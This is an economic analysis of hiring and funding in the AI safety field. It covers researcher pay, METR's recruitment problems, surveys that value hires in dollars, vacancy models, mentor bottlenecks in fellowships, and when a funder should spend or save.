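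Pay is also high for other reasons. Senior researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning, and Meta has reportedly offered packages of $100 million. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster with almost no benefit to society. It also admits that nobody has a good way to measure researchers' quality, so it can't say how much of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect.

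A company may hire researchers partly to keep them from competitors. *Defensive Hiring* proposes that established firms recruit researchers to raise wage costs for potential rivals. This strategy works best when few researchers are available and the firm has a lot to protect. It could help explain why the number and pay of US researchers rose between 1929 and 2020 while productivity growth slowed. The paper does not show that AI companies behave this way, but if they do, they pay researchers more than the research is worth to them.

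All of this concerns what a researcher is worth to the company. Their value to AI safety could be much lower if they mostly make products more capable, or even negative if that work increases the danger. It could also be much higher, because a safety technique that every developer can copy for free might benefit the whole world, while the company that paid for it can collect only a small part of that benefit. A safety funder therefore can't tell from company salaries which researchers to support.

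Offers from AI companies affect what the funder has to pay. If the companies double their offers, a non-profit must raise its own or lose people, though its researchers are no better at safety than before. It will then keep only the staff who are worth the higher price, so the value of its last hire rises because it employs fewer people. Growth in safety funding would also raise pay, but it should increase the number of staff. Looking at pay and headcount together can therefore help separate the two causes. McAleese's estimates show the field growing from 400 to 1,100 people between 2022 and 2025, so competition from companies has not shrunk the field overall, although his totals include the companies' own safety teams.

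### METR's hiring problem

Much can remain unclear even when an employer publishes its salaries, as METR does. In 2024 METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000 a year, and research engineers up to $420,000. By March 2026, it listed a range of $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. In June it was offering technical staff about $286,000 to $503,000, 12 to 14% more than in March, and was open to paying exceptional people much more. An August listing for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* went up to $579,000, though that job is specialised.

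In an interview with Business Insider that August, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money it needed but still could not hire enough people because talent was scarce. It had 35 staff, and she ideally wanted a team many times larger. The Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

Barnes had described the problem differently in an earlier appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, probably from 2025. Growing the team was already METR's central constraint, but she wrote that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". She had reason to emphasize money when asking for donations and people when trying to hire. Even so, the two statements are consistent, because once METR had more money, it could offer higher pay, and the number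 of suitable people who would accept became the tighter limit.

If METR valued another researcher at much more than $500,000, it would have a reason to offer more, and it did keep raising its offers. But raising pay further could be expensive if existing staff had to get the raise too. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 35 staff earn $500,000 and that paying everyone $600,000 would attract five more people. The raises would cost $3.5 million a year and the new salaries $3 million, so each new researcher would cost $1.3 million a year. METR might value another researcher at $1 million and still have good reason not to raise its salaries. It could reduce this cost by offering more only to exceptional newcomers, if its other staff didn't mind.

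The published ranges also leave out equity. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but a company can add shares that may be worth as much as the salary. METR is therefore still asking many candidates to accept much lower total pay. If a typical researcher at a leading company earns a million dollars in total, a METR salary of $500,000 would be half that.

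In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he moved to METR because he feared that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. According to 金融界, METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more company employees might join if governments set up a clear regulatory system. If he is right, changing the law could attract more candidates than another raise would, and METR's difficulty in hiring at $500,000 would partly reflect doubts about how much influence an outside evaluator has.

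If METR chooses sensibly whom it hires, it thinks another similar researcher would be worth at least what it pays its current staff. The value to the field could be lower, since Anthropic's safety team, for example, lost a researcher when Benton moved.

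## What employers say a hire is worth

A salary shows only the least that an employer thinks a hire is worth. Asking employers how much money would make up for losing that person can show how much more the hire is worth to them.

Suppose a non-profit pays a researcher $200,000 a year, and its director would accept losing the researcher for three years in return for $900,000, but no less. The non-profit would also save $600,000 in salary, so three years of the researcher's work are worth $1.5 million to it, or $500,000 a year. That $500,000 is a shadow price, though it comes from the director's judgement, not a calculation. The $900,000 is the gap between the shadow price and the market price over three years.

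### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours put this question to leaders in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its organisations work on global poverty, animal welfare and threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked leaders to consider "a typical recent Senior/Junior hire" and say how much compensation would make them indifferent to that person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) instead asked about "that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years.

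| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 2017 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Median, 2018 | $450,000 | $3 million |
| Mean, 2018 | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 10th percentile, 2018 | $60,000 | $380,000 |
| 90th percentile, 2018 | $3.2 million | $20 million |

The median for senior hires tripled in a year, although 80,000 Hours thought the answers were very similar to the earlier ones. Each survey had only about 25 answers to this question, and they varied so much that a change in a few respondents could have caused the jump. Only five of the 37 people in the 2018 survey came from organisations that work wholly on AI.

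Figures in the millions may be plausible for some employers. 80,000 Hours' *Recap*, a later discussion of the results, uses GiveWell as an example. GiveWell recommends charities to donors, and its 25 or so staff directed about $100 million a year. Someone who made those recommendations 3% better would add as much value in three years as $9 million in donations, before subtracting salary and management time.

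The 2017 survey also asked how much more good each organisation could do with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The median answers were 28% and 40%, and the means were 36% and 48%. This is close to the question needed to estimate σ. If doubling both would double the good done, the medians imply a σ below one (1.28 × 1.40 = 1.79, which is less than 2), but the means imply a σ of almost exactly one (1.36 × 1.48 = 2.01). Eighteen quick answers are too little evidence to choose between these estimates, and neither money nor applicants are really inputs. Still, the leaders thought more of either would help, so they did not see talent as the kind of bottleneck a factory can have, where more of anything else adds no output.

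### Different questions in 2024

In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders from across effective altruism. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports the results. The survey replaced the old question with three new ones. How much money would make an employer indifferent about hiring its second choice instead of its first? How much would make it indifferent about "that role not being filled"? How much would the whole community need to receive to be indifferent about gaining a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire?

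| Comparison | Mean for a junior | Mean for a senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of an unfilled post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A similar person joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The organisers had chosen attendees mainly for their knowledge of the movement's public image and funding, so these are not figures for AI safety employers. The highest answer to each question was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Attendees had half an hour for the whole survey, and several later wrote that they had felt rushed.

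Employers valued a senior hire, compared with an unfilled post, at only a fifth of the 2018 mean, but the questions were different. The 2018 question was about losing an existing employee for three years, with that person unable to work anywhere else and no allowance for a replacement.

How much a hire is worth depends heavily on who could replace them. According to the 2024 means, a runner-up would provide about two-thirds of the first choice's value. A finalist whom one employer rejects could therefore be worth a great deal to another that has found nobody. *More Sharing of Top Candidates* (Friedrich, 2025) recommends that employers refer such finalists to each other.

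It also matters whether the question is about a past hire or a future one. Suppose half of all new hires turn out to be worth $1 million to their employer, the other half are worth nothing and soon leave, and recruiting each one costs $100,000. Each person who stays is worth $1 million, but hiring another person is worth only $400,000 on average. Asking about the loss of an employee may raise the figure further, because a director can easily picture an empty desk but not how colleagues would adapt.

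Respondents gave their highest figures on the community question because it covers a hire's whole career, including work for later employers. The median respondent put the value to the community at about five times the value to their own organisation. Moss and Sleegers suggest that a project that brings in one typical junior a year might therefore deserve a budget of $2 million. This holds only if the junior would not have joined anyway.

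A few very large answers can dominate a mean. The mean for a senior hire in 2017 was $7.6 million, against a median of $1 million, and leaving out one answer reduced the mean to $3.6 million. Moss and Sleegers prefer means because someone who recruits for many employers will gain the average value per recruit. But a mean gives most weight to the highest figures, and some of those may be high because the employer has little use for money.

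On all three 2024 questions, the median respondent valued a senior hire four to five times as much as a junior one. Moss and Sleegers think the difference in pay is probably smaller. If so, the gap between value and pay is wider for senior people, as it would be if they were the scarcer input.

### Why employers did not hire faster

Readers of the 2018 results saw a contradiction. Employers valued another hire at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so readers expected them to be recruiting as fast as they could. But together the employers had hired perhaps 30 to 50 people in the past year, and they had turned away applicants who looked qualified.

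80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) replied that the survey had asked about people whom employers had already found, trained and learned to trust. An employer would have to do all of that again for the next hire. Small organisations can also absorb only a few newcomers a year. If an organisation has five places, a better candidate for any of them is valuable, but a sixth good candidate is worth nothing to it that year. Managers may take a long time to trust a newcomer with important work, and one bad hire can demoralise a whole team.

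A commenter with recruitment experience agreed with most of this but thought it undermined the figures. The commenter argued that if hiring is so expensive, a new hire must be worth correspondingly less, and anyone choosing between a job and donating part of a high salary should use the lower value. A defender of the figures replied with a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and creates $10 million of value. A hire who adds another $1 million is clearly useful, but managers may have even better things to do than recruit. The critic answered that if managers could have produced $950,000 of value in the time they spent recruiting, the hire adds a net value of only $50,000.

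The critic's argument is consistent with Koopmans's condition that every activity in the best plan breaks even at the shadow prices. If managers divide their time well, their latest hire will be worth about as much as the best alternative use of the time spent recruiting and supervising that person. Much of the value that the survey credited to hires may therefore be the value of the managers' time. The high figures are still evidence that something is scarce, but it could be management.

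Recruitment alone is unlikely to explain the contradiction. If recruiting a junior takes a month of a senior colleague's time, and that month is worth five of the junior's, recruitment offsets five months of the junior's work, or 14% of their value over three years. Supervision could matter more. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. Subtracting that time leaves them worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing to the employer. The first produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much, and the employer has no reason to hire the third, even though they would do useful work.

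Employers could also have offered higher pay to attract people who needed less supervision. In their 2017 comments, several said that they would have to give existing staff the same raise, and one thought that suitable people "just don't really exist". Another guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10%, which implies a supply elasticity of 0.2. By the monopsony formula, one more person would cost such an employer about six times the salary, or $1.8 million over three years at $100,000 a year. An employer that truthfully said it would take $1 million to make up for losing someone could therefore still decide not to raise its offers.

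Another commenter thought the dispute confused senior people with juniors. In this commenter's view, the field would take almost every senior person who met its high standards, but juniors need more of managers' time than it can spare. The member of 80,000 Hours who wrote the survey question conceded that asking about past hires was probably a mistake.

*80,000 Hours says we need more people* asks why funders don't spend more on middle managers and training if organisations can't absorb the people their field needs. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, raised the old complaint that organisations plead for applicants, then reject all of the thousands of very smart people who respond. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient often hires recent graduates, within the limits of its management capacity.

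### Money as a measuring rod

These surveys measure people in dollars, but a dollar is not worth the same to every organisation. What an employer states is really a ratio:

stated value = gain from the hire / gain from an extra dollar

The denominator of this fraction is λ, the shadow price of money. Suppose a hire would add 10 units of output, after all costs, at each of two organisations. The first is short of money and could produce one more unit with each extra $100,000, so it would ask for $1 million to go without the hire. The second already has funding for everything it can manage and would need an extra $1 million to produce one more unit, so it would ask for $10 million, even though the hire would add the same output at both. The mean answer in a survey of the two would be $5.5 million.

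If the second organisation could pass the money on to the first, it should also ask for only $1 million. 80,000 Hours suspected that many respondents had missed this, because the question was about compensating their own organisation. It drafted a replacement question in which a genie either creates a suitable applicant or gives a sum of money to whichever organisations the respondent chooses. This would measure every hire against the best available use of money and compare two gains instead of a gain and a loss.

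Even when a survey names a single payer, respondents may value that payer's money differently. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, should pay to add someone able to do technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. But 80,000 Hours noted that some respondents may have imagined the money coming from that year's grants in related areas, while others imagined it coming from the last dollars the funder would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later. Respondents who imagined those last dollars, and thought them less valuable than current grants, would have given a higher figure for the same researcher.

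The 2024 survey provides some evidence on how quickly the value of extra funding falls. Leaders estimated how much their organisations could absorb from a hypothetical new funder who would support them for a year until their marginal spending became "less than half as cost-effective as it is now". The median was $5 million and the mean was $7.84 million. The total for the organisations at the forum was $86.25 million, after Rethink Priorities excluded one that planned to give the money to others.

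These organisations could therefore still use more money. If the value of an extra dollar falls steadily by half over the first $5 million, the first $1.45 million, the mean value of a senior hire, loses about 7% of its value on average. So the size of the compensation hardly distorts a typical organisation's answer. But the question measures how fast λ falls, not its initial level. An organisation that already gets little from an extra dollar could absorb millions more before that small gain halved, and would still quote a very large sum for a hire.

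### Estimates for AI safety

An informal survey by Scott Alexander, probably from 2024, avoided part of this problem by measuring value in researchers. He asked people with experience in AI alignment how various goods compared with one more technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. One of the goods was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared their values. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which used 50 of the responses, the median answer implied that a researcher was worth $125,000.

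This figure is a twentieth of the $2.5 million from 2018. Money looks more valuable when a good grantmaker can spend it, so less money equals the value of a researcher. The researchers also differ, since the 2018 question assumed someone who could get a job at a leading organisation, and a new fellowship graduate may never find a job in the field.

Even the lower figure suggests that training was worth expanding. One commenter estimated that $100,000, Alexander's rounded figure, was four to five times what it cost MATS to add a fellow. Another objected that Alexander had asked about a typical graduate, while a larger programme would have to admit weaker ones. The first commenter replied that mentors look for different things, so applicants can't be put in a single ranking from best to worst.

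No newer survey seems to give a value for AI safety hires. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covered 38 leaders of organisations that work on advanced AI, but reported only which people they needed. Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Mandarin speakers were among the hardest to find. The Meta Coordination Forum met again in 2025, apparently without publishing new valuations. In spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still cited the 2024 survey, but expressed uncertainty about how far its results applied to the field.

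Muehlhauser came close to putting a value on a hire in his 2026 appeal for grantmakers. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He also wrote that Coefficient often leaves the post unfilled when a strong candidate declines an offer, so the candidate's value often shouldn't be measured against a runner-up's.

The grantmaker's value comes from getting the $30 million spent sooner, because Coefficient could still spend it a year later without the hire. In 2018 the median leader discounted future donations by 16% a year. At that rate, $30 million spent a year late is worth $25.9 million today, so avoiding the delay is worth about $4.1 million, before subtracting the grantmaker's salary and any interest the money would have earned. The value would be higher if the next few years are unusually important for AI safety,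 and lower if the extra grants would go to much weaker projects than those Coefficient already funds.

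## What vacancies and applicant numbers reveal

Employers who say that a hire is worth a million dollars should have posts they are trying to fill. An unfilled post is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the employer has usually set aside money for the salary. But the post may be unfilled because the employer is offering too little or overlooking good applicants, rather than because suitable people are scarce. American economists argued about these possibilities in the 1950s, when employers complained that they couldn't find enough scientists and engineers.

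### Two accounts of a shortage of scientists

Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, considered what people might mean by a shortage. Some meant that the country had fewer scientists than it needed for a goal such as keeping ahead of the Soviet Union, but Blank and Stigler rejected this because it had no clear criterion. Others might mean that employers wanted more scientists than they could hire at the going salary, and that something stopped salaries or workers from adjusting. According to Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, Blank and Stigler found no sign of such barriers among engineers between 1929 and 1954.

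They settled on defining a shortage as a supply of workers that grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries. Employers then bid against each other, so pay should rise relative to other occupations. *Science, Technology, and Government*, a libertarian account of the episode from the Mises Institute, reports that engineers' pay had instead fallen since 1939 relative to that of doctors, lawyers, manufacturing workers and even clergymen. Engineers also moved easily between employers, so it was hard to argue that a few powerful companies were holding their pay down.

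The complaints grew louder after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, although *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958) noted that some engineers were losing their jobs because of a recession. Arrow and Capron took the unfilled posts more seriously in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), and wanted to explain how vacancies could last for years when nothing prevented employers from raising salaries.

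They answered that salaries take time to adjust. When demand rises, an employer first has to notice that it can't fill its posts at the current salary. It then has to decide how much more to offer, and how many people it still wants at the higher salary. Workers have to hear about the better offers and decide whether to move. By then, demand may have risen again, in which case salaries keep rising but stay below the level needed to fill the posts.

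Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics. For a single occupation, let X be the number of vacancies and w the salary. Employers want g more workers each year at any given salary. Each extra dollar of pay attracts *a* more workers and leads employers to drop *b* posts. Salaries rise by k dollars a year for each vacancy, so

dw/dt = kX and dX/dt = g − k(a + b)X

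Vacancies start at zero and grow until rising pay closes them as fast as growing demand opens them. This happens when X = g/(k(a + b)).

Suppose a field begins with as many mentors as posts, all paid $300,000, and employers want 12 more mentors each year. Each $10,000 raise brings in one more mentor and makes employers drop three posts. Employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for each vacancy. The field has about 10 vacancies after one year, 17 after two and 26 after five, eventually levelling off at 30. Pay is then rising by $30,000 a year, which closes 12 vacancies a year, as many as the growth in demand opens.

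With 30 vacancies, the most valuable unfilled post is worth $100,000 a year more to its employer than the salary, so the vacancies indicate a gap of that size between shadow price and market price. If employers raised pay twice as fast in response to each vacancy, there would be only 15 vacancies in the long run and the gap would be $50,000, but pay would still rise by $30,000 a year. The number of vacancies therefore depends on how quickly employers respond to them as well as on how fast demand is growing. If demand stopped growing, half of the vacancies would disappear in under two years.

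Arrow and Capron named three causes of a lasting shortage: demand that rises quickly and persistently, supply that responds little to pay, and employers that are slow to raise pay. All three plausibly apply to mentors in AI safety. Funding has grown several-fold since 2024, a mentor takes years to train, and a non-profit may have to wait for its next grant before it can offer higher pay.

Monopsony and pay ceilings can also produce vacancies that last for years, but in those cases pay is flat and demand isn't growing. The lab described earlier, which paid 20 researchers $200,000 each, would hire another at that salary but wouldn't raise everyone's pay to get one. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, gives the example of American school systems that have to pay all teachers on the same scale and struggle to hire maths teachers because industry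 offers maths graduates more. Changing the pay scale might help them more than a new training programme. METR's rising salary offers fit Arrow and Capron's account better, at least for experienced technical staff.

### Which vacancy figures carry information

The number of vacancies on a given day is the easiest figure to collect but one of the least useful. It equals the number of posts that open each month multiplied by the average number of months they take to fill. An organisation that opens six posts a month and fills each in two months has 12 vacancies. So does one that opens one post a month and takes a year to fill it, but only the second has trouble hiring.

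Time to fill distinguishes these two cases, as does the monthly number of hires per vacancy, which is 0.5 at the first organisation and 0.08 at the second. But a long search can have several causes. Kellogg Insight's *When You’re Stuck on “Help Wanted”* describes research in which fast-growing companies had the longest searches. Longer searches also went with higher wages, so low pay did not fully explain them.

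To learn whether candidates are scarce, one also has to count them. Economists often assume that vacancies and job-seekers produce hires in much the way that inputs produce output:

hires = A × U^b × V^(1 − b)

Here V is the number of vacancies, U is the number of unemployed candidates, b lies between zero and one, and A measures how efficiently employers and candidates find each other. Suppose b is 0.5 and A is 0.1. A field with 100 vacancies and 400 candidates makes 20 hires a month, so a post takes about five months to fill. If the number of candidates falls to 100, hires drop to 10 a month and a post takes ten months. If there are still 400 candidates but A halves, a post also takes ten months.

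Time to fill is the same in both cases, but the number of vacancies per candidate is 1 when candidates are scarce and 0.25 when matching is poor. A change in demand usually moves a labour market along the Beveridge curve, a downward-sloping plot of vacancies against unemployment. Worse matching shifts the curve outwards, so there are more vacancies at any level of unemployment. Köllő and colleagues point out that a market can stay in this state for a long time, with many people looking for work while employers struggle to fill posts, perhaps because candidates have the wrong skills or live in the wrong places.

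Vacancies can also understate a shortage. In Hungary, more than 80% of industrial companies complained of a shortage, but barely 2% of posts were vacant. Some companies never advertise because they assume that the people they want aren't available. Others complain because they hope to get government money. Köllő and colleagues cite a study which found that Russian firms that complained of a shortage paid less than average and didn't respond by raising wages or training more people.

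### How an official test uses vacancies

The UK's Migration Advisory Committee has to judge which occupations are short of workers, because its advice affects who can get a visa. Its *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) reviewed 82 occupations and looked at trends since 2019 in wages, vacancies and hours worked. Hours matter because employers often try cheaper remedies before they raise pay. In the late 1980s, for example, American hospitals that were short of nurses asked existing staff to work more overtime and gave some of the work to less qualified colleagues.

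Each indicator can mislead on its own. Vacancies rise when many people leave an unpleasant job, even if replacements are easy to find. Hours rise during a temporary rush, and wages can rise because of a new union agreement. A shortage is more likely when all three rise together, but the committee still found the data rarely conclusive. It never passed or failed an occupation on data alone, and relied heavily on evidence from employers, unions and government departments, though it called much of this evidence weak.

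The committee recommended 28 occupations, each for 18 months. Occupations also needed a credible plan to train and recruit British workers, and the committee gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt, so 28 isn't a count of shortages. The committee also took account of the wider labour market. Britain had one vacancy for every unemployed person in 2022 but only 0.4 in early 2026, so employers had less reason to expect difficulty recruiting.

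Veneri used statistics alone to look for labor shortages in 68 American occupations between 1992 and 1997. The test flagged an occupation if its employment growth was at least 50% above average, its wage growth at least 30% above average and its unemployment rate at least 30% below average. Only seven occupations met all three criteria. Independent reports confirmed a severe shortage of special education teachers, but Veneri found little or no supporting evidence for the other six, which included dental hygienists and mechanical engineers. An occupation can therefore meet all three criteria without having a shortage.

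AI safety has no statistics comparable to the UK's. Nobody publishes the number of vacancies in the field, how long they stay open or how many qualified people are looking for work. The field does have many applicants.

### What AI safety's applicant numbers mean

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's own research, which she had not yet published. MATS offered places to 5.7% of its applicants for summer 2026. Yet many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for policy work.

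An acceptance rate is the share of applications accepted, and one person can send several applications. If fellowships accept 3% of applications and produce 2,250 fellows in a year, the middle of the range expected for 2026, they receive 75,000 applications. If each person applies to five programmes, 15% of the 15,000 applicants get a place. The rate would also fall if applying became easier, for instance because AI systems helped people write applications, even though nobody new had joined the field.

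The number of fellows is a better guide to how many juniors will want jobs. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of all 2026 fellows did the same, about 1,800 would enter a field that had roughly 1,100 people in September 2025, by McAleese's low count. The real number should be smaller, because some fellows attend more than one programme and MATS probably places its alumni better than most programmes do. Still, employers would have to expand very quickly to hire them all.

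Meanwhile, some posts stay empty, and organisations report difficulty hiring research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers. Anecdotal evidence suggests that operations and other generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, hardly any of whom meet the employer's expectations.

Laws that require outside auditors to check AI companies' safety practices may create new demand for staff. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that Illinois passed such a law in July. A stronger bill in Massachusetts, still under negotiation in November, would require yearly audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin writes that too few people have the right skills to staff a system that demanding. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs auditing standards, thinks the problem is serious but not insurmountable.

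So far this is mostly a shortfall against a goal, which Blank and Stigler rejected as a definition of shortage, because most of the posts do not exist yet. If the Massachusetts bill passes, though, it will create demand for auditors in paid posts, and that demand could grow faster than anyone can train them. Two members of Congress are working on a federal bill that would let the government do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors, which would spread the rise in demand over a longer period.

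Auditors would probably recruit from METR, which already does similar work, and from companies' safety teams. In Arrow's full model, which covers several occupations whose members can do each other's jobs, pay rises in all of them even if demand grows in only one. Auditing laws could therefore make mentors more expensive and harder to find even if research organisations had no plans to grow. Pay for mentors would then pass Blank and Stigler's test because of demand for auditing rather than mentoring.

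### Why many applicants and empty posts can coexist

Sorting applicants and posts by seniority, as in the nested model of juniors, mentors and compute, explains part of the puzzle. Most fellowship applicants are junior, while many of the hardest posts to fill require experience. But this doesn't explain why organisations reject so many applicants for junior posts, or why fellowships leave places empty.

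The simplest explanation for empty places is that too few applicants are good enough. A programme with 1,000 applicants and 30 places will have empty places if only 20 people meet its standard, and another 1,000 weak applications won't fill them. The policy fellowships with spare places may be examples. But programmes choose their own standards. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* cites the management scholar Peter Cappelli, who objects that claims of a shortage treat wages and job requirements as fixed. When candidates become harder to find, some employers discover that a less qualified person can do the job after some training.

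That training takes a senior colleague's time, which suggests another explanation. The employers John Teichman interviewed for MATS Research said they were extremely selective because nobody was free to supervise newcomers. They wanted people who could set their own direction and contribute almost immediately.

Suppose a junior's work is worth $250,000 a year, the salary is $150,000 and the junior needs 200 hours of a mentor's time. Hiring the junior makes sense only if an hour of the mentor's time is worth less than $500 elsewhere. At $300 an hour the organisation gains $40,000, and at $600 it loses $20,000. A senior candidate whose work is worth $400,000, who has a salary of $300,000 and who needs only 50 hours would still bring a gain of $70,000 at $600 an hour. The organisation will therefore reject the junior and keep looking for a senior, even if it has money for both.

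In this example the junior falls below the organisation's standard, but that standard depends on the shadow price of a mentor's hour. An employer could truthfully report that its applicants weren't good enough when the underlying problem was a shortage of mentors. More mentors would lower the standard, and some of the same applicants would get jobs.

AI may be raising the standard further. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI has designed code badly, while juniors often accept bad code that someone has to rewrite later. If AI can do much of a junior's work but still needs an experienced person to check it, a junior has to offer more to justify the supervision. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

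A shortage of mentors explains the empty fellowship places less well. If mentors' hours limited a fellowship, they would all be in use and there would be no room for more fellows. But the spare capacity may be in desks and stipends, with every mentor already busy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* doesn't distinguish spare mentor hours from spare desks and stipends.

Its author suspects that fellowships also lose good people through poor selection. Reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Suppose a programme picks the 30 highest scorers from 1,000 applicants, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. If both are normally distributed, the programme will admit only about six of the 30 best applicants. The people it admits will still be well above average,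 so it may never notice that it turned down better ones.

Mistakes of this kind change who gets a place, but they leave places empty only if the programme is also cautious. Suppose it admits only people whom it expects to perform at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average applicant. With perfect information, 67 of the 1,000 would qualify. With a correlation of 0.5, a sensible reviewer will treat half of a high score's distance above the average as luck, so an applicant needs to score 3 standard deviations above average, and only one or two will. The programme could then leave most of its places empty despite having 65 suitable applicants, because it can't confidently identify them.

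This fits what employers told Teichman. They gave most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. They said they relied on these signals because supervision was too scarce to risk a bad hire. They found ordinary academic references little use, because professors describe all their students as brilliant. Good references also take up senior people's time, since somebody has to work with the candidate first. A shortage of mentors can therefore make employers worse at choosing candidates, as well as raising the standard they set.

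The interviews support the mentor explanation best for junior jobs, while caution or a high standard seems more likely to explain the empty fellowship places. But Teichman recorded impressions, not hiring data. Employers also know when they have no time to supervise but rarely learn what became of the people they rejected, so interviews with them probably understate the harm done by poor selection.

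### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about figures that organisations could collect.

| Evidence | Too few good applicants | Too few mentors | Poor selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors' hours | Some unused | Fully used | Some unused |
| Effect of another mentor on junior hiring | Small | Large | Small |
| Two reviewers' scores for the same applicant | Similar | Similar | Often different |
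| Later work of rejected applicants | Mostly weak | Good where they had supervision | Often as good as that of accepted ones |

Organisations already know when a senior researcher joined or left and how many juniors they hired in the following year. If hiring rises after an arrival and falls after a departure, the number of mentors probably limits hiring. Departures are better evidence, because an organisation often recruits a senior researcher when it has already decided to grow.

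Programmes could also record why they rejected each person. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends telling applicants when they met the standard but the programme or its mentors had no room. If programmes did this and published the total, anyone could see how many good applicants they had turned away for lack of room. The total would depend on each programme's own judgement of who was good enough, so it wouldn't reveal errors in selection.

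To find those errors, a second reviewer could score a sample of applications without seeing the first scores. Similar scores would not prove that selection works, since both reviewers could value the wrong things. Tracking how rejected applicants do later would be more informative, especially if another programme accepted them. MATS and the Astra Fellowship look for somewhat different people, so each probably rejects some applicants whom the other trains. They could compare how those people do.

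A fellowship could fill its empty places by lottery from the applicants just below its cut-off. If the lottery winners did about as well as the other fellows, the fellowship's standard was too high or its scores were unreliable. If they did well only when they had unusually attentive mentors, supervision was the limit. Some of Teichman's interviewees proposed a shorter version, four-week work trials, which would let them observe four or five times as many candidates as they do now. Trials would improve selection, but each would need somebody senior to supervise it.

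## What unspent money reveals

Unspent money shows that a funder has plenty only in a model with a single period, after which leftover money is useless. In that model, a funder that ends the year with $50 million in the bank would have gained nothing from another dollar, because complementary slackness gives an idle input a shadow price of zero. But a funder can save a dollar for next year and earn interest on it, whereas a mentor can't save a free Tuesday.

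### When a funder should wait

Let λ₁ be the good that one more dollar would do this year, and λ₂ the good it would do next year. The funder can only estimate λ₂, so E[λ₂] stands for its expected value. A dollar kept for a year at interest rate r becomes 1 + r dollars, so the funder should keep it if

(1 + r) × E[λ₂] > λ₁

Suppose r is 5% and a dollar does 1 unit of good today. If the funder expects a dollar to do 0.8 units next year, waiting yields 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 units, and it should spend now. If it expects 1.1 units, waiting yields 1.155 units, and it should wait. The two options are equal if it expects about 0.95 units.

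A funder with more than one dollar should divide its money between years the way the mentor divided 25 hours between two teams. Suppose the good a field does each year is proportional to the square root of the money it receives, and one funder has $100 million for two years. If nobody else gives anything, the funder should spend $49 million in the first year and keep $51 million for the second. More than half of its money is then unspent at the end of the first year, even though another dollar would still do good in either year.

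How much the funder should spend now depends on what other donors plan to give. If they are certain to give $200 million next year, the funder should spend its whole $100 million now, because money spent next year will go to weaker projects. If there is an even chance that they will give $200 million or nothing, the funder should spend about $66 million now and keep $34 million in case they give nothing.

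Coefficient Giving is in roughly this position. It expects a wave of new donors but doesn't know how much they will give or when. In September 2026 it also argued that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. A funder that believes this has little reason to hold money back by choice. Someone else could reasonably disagree, because each dollar could achieve more in two years if the field has many more mentors by then, though training those mentors takes money now.

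### Other reasons for idle money

Waiting is only one of several reasons why money goes unspent, and each leaves different traces.

| Why the money is idle | What to look for | What another dollar would do this year |
|---|---|---|
| The funder expects better uses later | A plan to spend more in later years | Join the reserve |
| Remaining projects are below the funding bar | Staff assessed the projects and turned them down | Join the reserve, unless the funder lowers its bar |
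| Too few staff to assess grants | Proposals wait unread, and spending rises after a hire | Little, unless the funder enlarges other grants |
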